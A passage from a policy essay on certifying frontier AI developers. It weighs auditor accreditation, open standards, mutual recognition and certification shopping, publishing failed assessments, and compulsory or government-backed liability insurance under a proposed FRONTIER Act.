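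Accreditation is most useful against auditors who are incompetent or have open conflicts of interest. It takes time and money, and it can protect established firms, as MET's long wait for OSHA's recognition showed. It also doesn't test whether the standard is strict enough. Accreditation is a weaker check when one certifier becomes indispensable, as UL did. If the Commerce Department had licensed only one IVO, revoking that licence would leave the largest developers with no legal way to get an assessment, so officials would look hard for reasons not to revoke it. The government could reduce this problem by paying a second qualified body to stay ready, or by keeping enough staff at CAISI to take over temporarily.

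### Opening the standard to outsiders

Free access to a standard's text lets researchers and rejected applicants see what a mark requires. This access costs little to provide, and AIUC already offers it. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to submit their benchmarks and methods to the department, but not to publish their full plans. Published assessment reports would describe the methods used, with redactions.

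An owner that keeps its tests secret could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could judge past tests without spoiling current ones. But a critic who finds a weak requirement still cannot make the owner change it. Publishing a standard's text works better if the owner must also answer objections in public, as Fromer proposes for certification marks.

Mutual recognition, under which a law or contract accepts equivalent certificates from several owners, is the most direct remedy for lock-in. Its drawback is certification shopping, which gets worse as the number of owners grows. Suppose a regulator tries to approve only IVOs whose pass mark is equivalent to 70 out of 100, but judges strictness imperfectly, so the real pass marks vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 5. If developers can find the laxest IVO, the effective pass mark averages about 67 with two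 approved IVOs and 64 with five. With five, the regulator would have to aim for about 76 to get an effective pass mark of 70.

Publishing failed assessments would help buyers and regulators compare owners. If one IVO fails 20% of its applicants and another fails none from a similar group, the second deserves a closer look. The FRONTIER Act would make both favorable and unfavorable assessments public, with some details removed. In a voluntary scheme, publishing failures could deter the developers who most need checking, just as no website wanted TRUSTe's icon for bad privacy policies. The owner could instead publish only totals at first, and later name only the developers whose certificates it withdrew.

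As with AIUC-1, results from first attempts would reveal more than overall pass rates, especially if a second laboratory repeated some of the tests.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer pays for its own mistakes. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers want to reduce accidents because lower risks let them attract customers with lower premiums, and because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. Car insurers, for example, use devices that monitor how people drive. A developer could still shop for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that offered a dangerous developer a low price would expect to lose money.

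Insurers would have to know which developers are dangerous, and they mostly don't yet. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers claim to have exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they would pay for AI's mistakes. If a law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the activity that had to be insured.

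An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would make insurance for frontier AI possible, because insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment. A law could combine insurance and verification by letting the insurer, rather than the developer, choose and instruct the independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would then depend on a client that loses money when a dangerous system passes.

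The policy's limit would still weaken the incentive to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe, which prevents an expected $50 million in harm a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save only an expected $1 million a year, so it would not cut the premium by nearly enough to pay for the safeguard. Compulsory insurance is therefore much better suited to leaked records and improper refunds than to the disasters the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent.

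Trout (2024) proposes that the government should cover AI disasters itself and charge developers according to the risk. If the charge reflected the full $50 billion, the developer in the example would save $50 million a year and install the safeguard. But officials would need to estimate the risk that private insurers cannot see. Trout accepts that the scheme's financial logic fails for existential risks, since a government could not pay for those either.

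Compulsory insurance could also create the dominant private mark it was supposed to make unnecessary. Insurers would save money by relying on one set of tests, as they once did with UL, and a developer that needed a policy would then need that mark. AIUC would be well placed to supply it, and some of the research on this subject comes from people connected to the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for example, gives an AIUC email address for its author, although AIUC did not fund the work. AIUC arranges policies that other insurers stand behind, so a law that simply required insurance would do little to make AIUC certify more carefully. The law would need to require whoever decides on the certificate to pay a fixed share of every claim. A startup could afford only a small share, but even 2% of a $50 million claim would cost it $1 million.
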